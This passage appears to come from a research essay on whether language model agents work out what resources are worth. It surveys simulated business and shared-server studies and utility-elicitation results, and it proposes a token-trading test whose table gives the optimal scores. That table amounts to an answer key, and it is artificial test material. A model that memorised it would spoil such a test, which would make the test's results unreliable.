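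Stock management tests marginal value better, because the agent must decide whether to buy one more unit. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a 90-day simulation of a perishable-goods wholesaler. In 107 of 136 audited cases, agents stocked less than 60% of their own written forecasts.

Ordering less than the forecast can be sensible. If a crate costs 6, sells for 10 and is worthless tomorrow, the agent should buy another only if the chance of selling it is above 60%. In this business, though, some customers reduce their orders for weeks after a shortage. If failing to supply a crate also loses 5 in later profit, having it when a customer wants it is worth 15, and the chance of selling it need only be above 40%. The agents seldom took this into account. They wrote that falling orders were linked to earlier shortages in only 21.4% of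 the business quarters with such customers. In 3.7%, the agent both noted the link and protected all its customers within three mornings. An agent that doesn't learn how shortages affect later orders will undervalue stock, much as an agent that hasn't discovered tomas undervalues fep.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model on records from these businesses. Once customers had consistent protection, coordinating stock, suppliers' delivery times and cash became a new problem. This is what we would expect from shadow prices, since relieving one shortage makes another input the scarce one.

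In more elaborate simulations, an agent runs a shop among changing suppliers and competitors (*Business Arena*, 2026) or a cereal manufacturer (*ERPBench*, 2026). These are useful for comparing business skill, but an agent's final balance depends on forecasting, planning and luck as well as valuation. We can't tell from it what exchange rate the agent was using, or whether the agent changed that rate when conditions changed.

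### Sharing a server that has recovered

A resource's value to an agent can depend on how many others are trying to use it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this with two simulated servers. Sixteen language model agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could handle six jobs per round. Server B could handle two per round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered.

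Agents rarely discovered A's recovery on their own. In controlled tests, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions when they had only the basic instructions or a reminder of them. After reading a 69-word explanation that A might recover, Haiku tried A in 99% of its choices and Luna in 58%, at least with one layout of the status report.

The researchers next gave agents a record showing that A had just completed a job. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

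$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2),$

so seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. If all nine go to A, only six jobs are completed and B does nothing. The table shows the averages over 24 groups per model.

| Model | Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 |

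Gemini's agents mostly chose B, the smaller server. The other four models sent almost every job to A. If eight agents are going to A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. Choosing B would also add one completed job to the group's total, whereas choosing A would add none. The agents had recognised that A was a resource again, but they didn't account for how crowding reduced its value.

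Ezaki and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the agents' identical inputs. All nine had the same prompt and couldn't see one another's choices, so they each chose A with the same probability. If that probability had been about 74%, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average, the most that independent choices can achieve, but in four of the models it was close to 100%. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained didn't solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised Sol's average to 7.38 and Gemini's to 7.42, because the agents' choices then varied with their numbers. When everyone in a group had the same number, Sol did worse than with no number.

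This is a failure of coordination as much as of pricing. No agent could know which of them should go to B, and each had instructions to finish its own job, not to help the group. Charging for places at A could have helped by giving some agents a reason to choose B.

### Exchange rates from stated choices

Researchers have also calculated exchange rates without any trading. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving some money or saving some lives. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first or last. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ that fitted the choices as well as possible:

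$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\dfrac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

To get exchange rates, they varied the quantity N of each good X and fitted a curve,

$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$

Quantities of two goods are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. If both goods have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of one are worth one unit of the other, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues used this method to calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also found that larger models made more consistent choices, with fewer cycles.

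*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) found that such exchange rates depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. Five models answered the same questions, first by themselves and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for money against lives it was 1.89 times. The rates are ratios of utilities, measured from an outcome of no change. These ratios are unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, so the median is more reliable than the extremes. The models may also have been guessing what each audience would want to read, which the experiment doesn't distinguish from a change in preferences.

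Other work raises similar doubts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' dollar valuations don't fit a single stable utility function. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models didn't write better essays, translations or reports when the prompt offered an outcome they supposedly valued more. Texts written for the better outcome won 48.6% of comparisons, about what chance would produce.

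Even perfectly stable rates of this kind wouldn't show that a model can work out what resources are worth. Lives are valuable in themselves, and no recipe determines how many lives in one country equal one in another. The corresponding rate in the token world is between blicks and tomas. The goal sets that rate directly by giving 3 points for a blick and 5 for a toma, so five blicks are worth three tomas. The rate between dax and fep has to be worked out from the goal, the recipes and the pile, and an agent can get it wrong. A model could give the same rate for blicks and tomas in every context and still be unable to work out what a fep is worth. Money is an exception among the outcomes, since it is a means, but the questions don't specify what it could buy.

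Mazeika and colleagues ran one small test of instrumental value, using 20 scenarios, each with two possible starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starts should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. They take this as evidence that the models value situations partly for what they cause. But a model that had learned from text how desirable each familiar situation is could produce the same pattern without calculating values from the possible endings.

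### A test of pricing

No experiment here combines goods that no model has read about, exchange rates that the experimenter can calculate, and a change partway through. An experiment in the token world could combine all three. In the first half, an agent would learn by trial how to make blicks and tomas, which score 3 and 5, from many piles of dax and fep. The experimenter would also offer to swap one dax for one fep, or one fep for one dax. In the second half, the experimenter would announce one change and repeat the offers without revealing the outcome of any trade.

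The table gives the best possible score with and without each trade. The pile is 10 dax and 16 fep in every row except the one where the agent loses some dax.

| Second half | No trade | Give a dax, get a fep | Give a fep, get a dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42 | 43 | 41 |
| A blick scores 4 | 46 | 44 | 48 |
| The agent loses four dax | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| A toma takes three fep | 36 | 35 | 37 |

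At first, the agent should give a dax for a fep and refuse the opposite trade. After any of the three changes, it should do the reverse. An agent with stored exchange rates would keep trading dax for feps, losing 2, 5 or 1 points per trade depending on the change. An agent that recomputes the rates would switch on the first offer. In a version that revealed the results of trades, an agent that switched only after several bad ones would have relearned the rates from experience.

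An agent's mistakes would also help show what it has learned. If it adjusts when it loses dax, but not when the scores or recipes change, it has probably learned what different piles are worth under the old rules. The new toma recipe is the hardest change to get right by association. Tomas now take more fep, which makes them a less good use of fep, so the shadow price of a fep falls from 2 points to 1, while that of a dax rises from 1 to 2. An agent relying on association might instead value fep more because each toma takes more of them.

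Before making any offers, the experimenter should ask the agent to predict what several combinations will make, so that a missing recipe isn't mistaken for bad pricing. Each offer should start from the same pile, since one trade can change the value of the next. The experimenter should also change the names between agents and vary whether the more valuable ingredient in the first half is the one that blicks and tomas use equally or the other one. Offering wugs would catch an agent that accepts anything. Varying the terms, such as offering three dax for two fep, would help find the rate at which the agent's decision changes.

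A strong language model given the recipes, scores and pile in one prompt could probably solve the problem as a textbook exercise. That would show that it can calculate a shadow price when the question is obvious. A more informative test would check whether it does so midway through a long game, when it has found the recipes itself, has been trading dax for fep at a profit for an hour, and nobody has mentioned prices.
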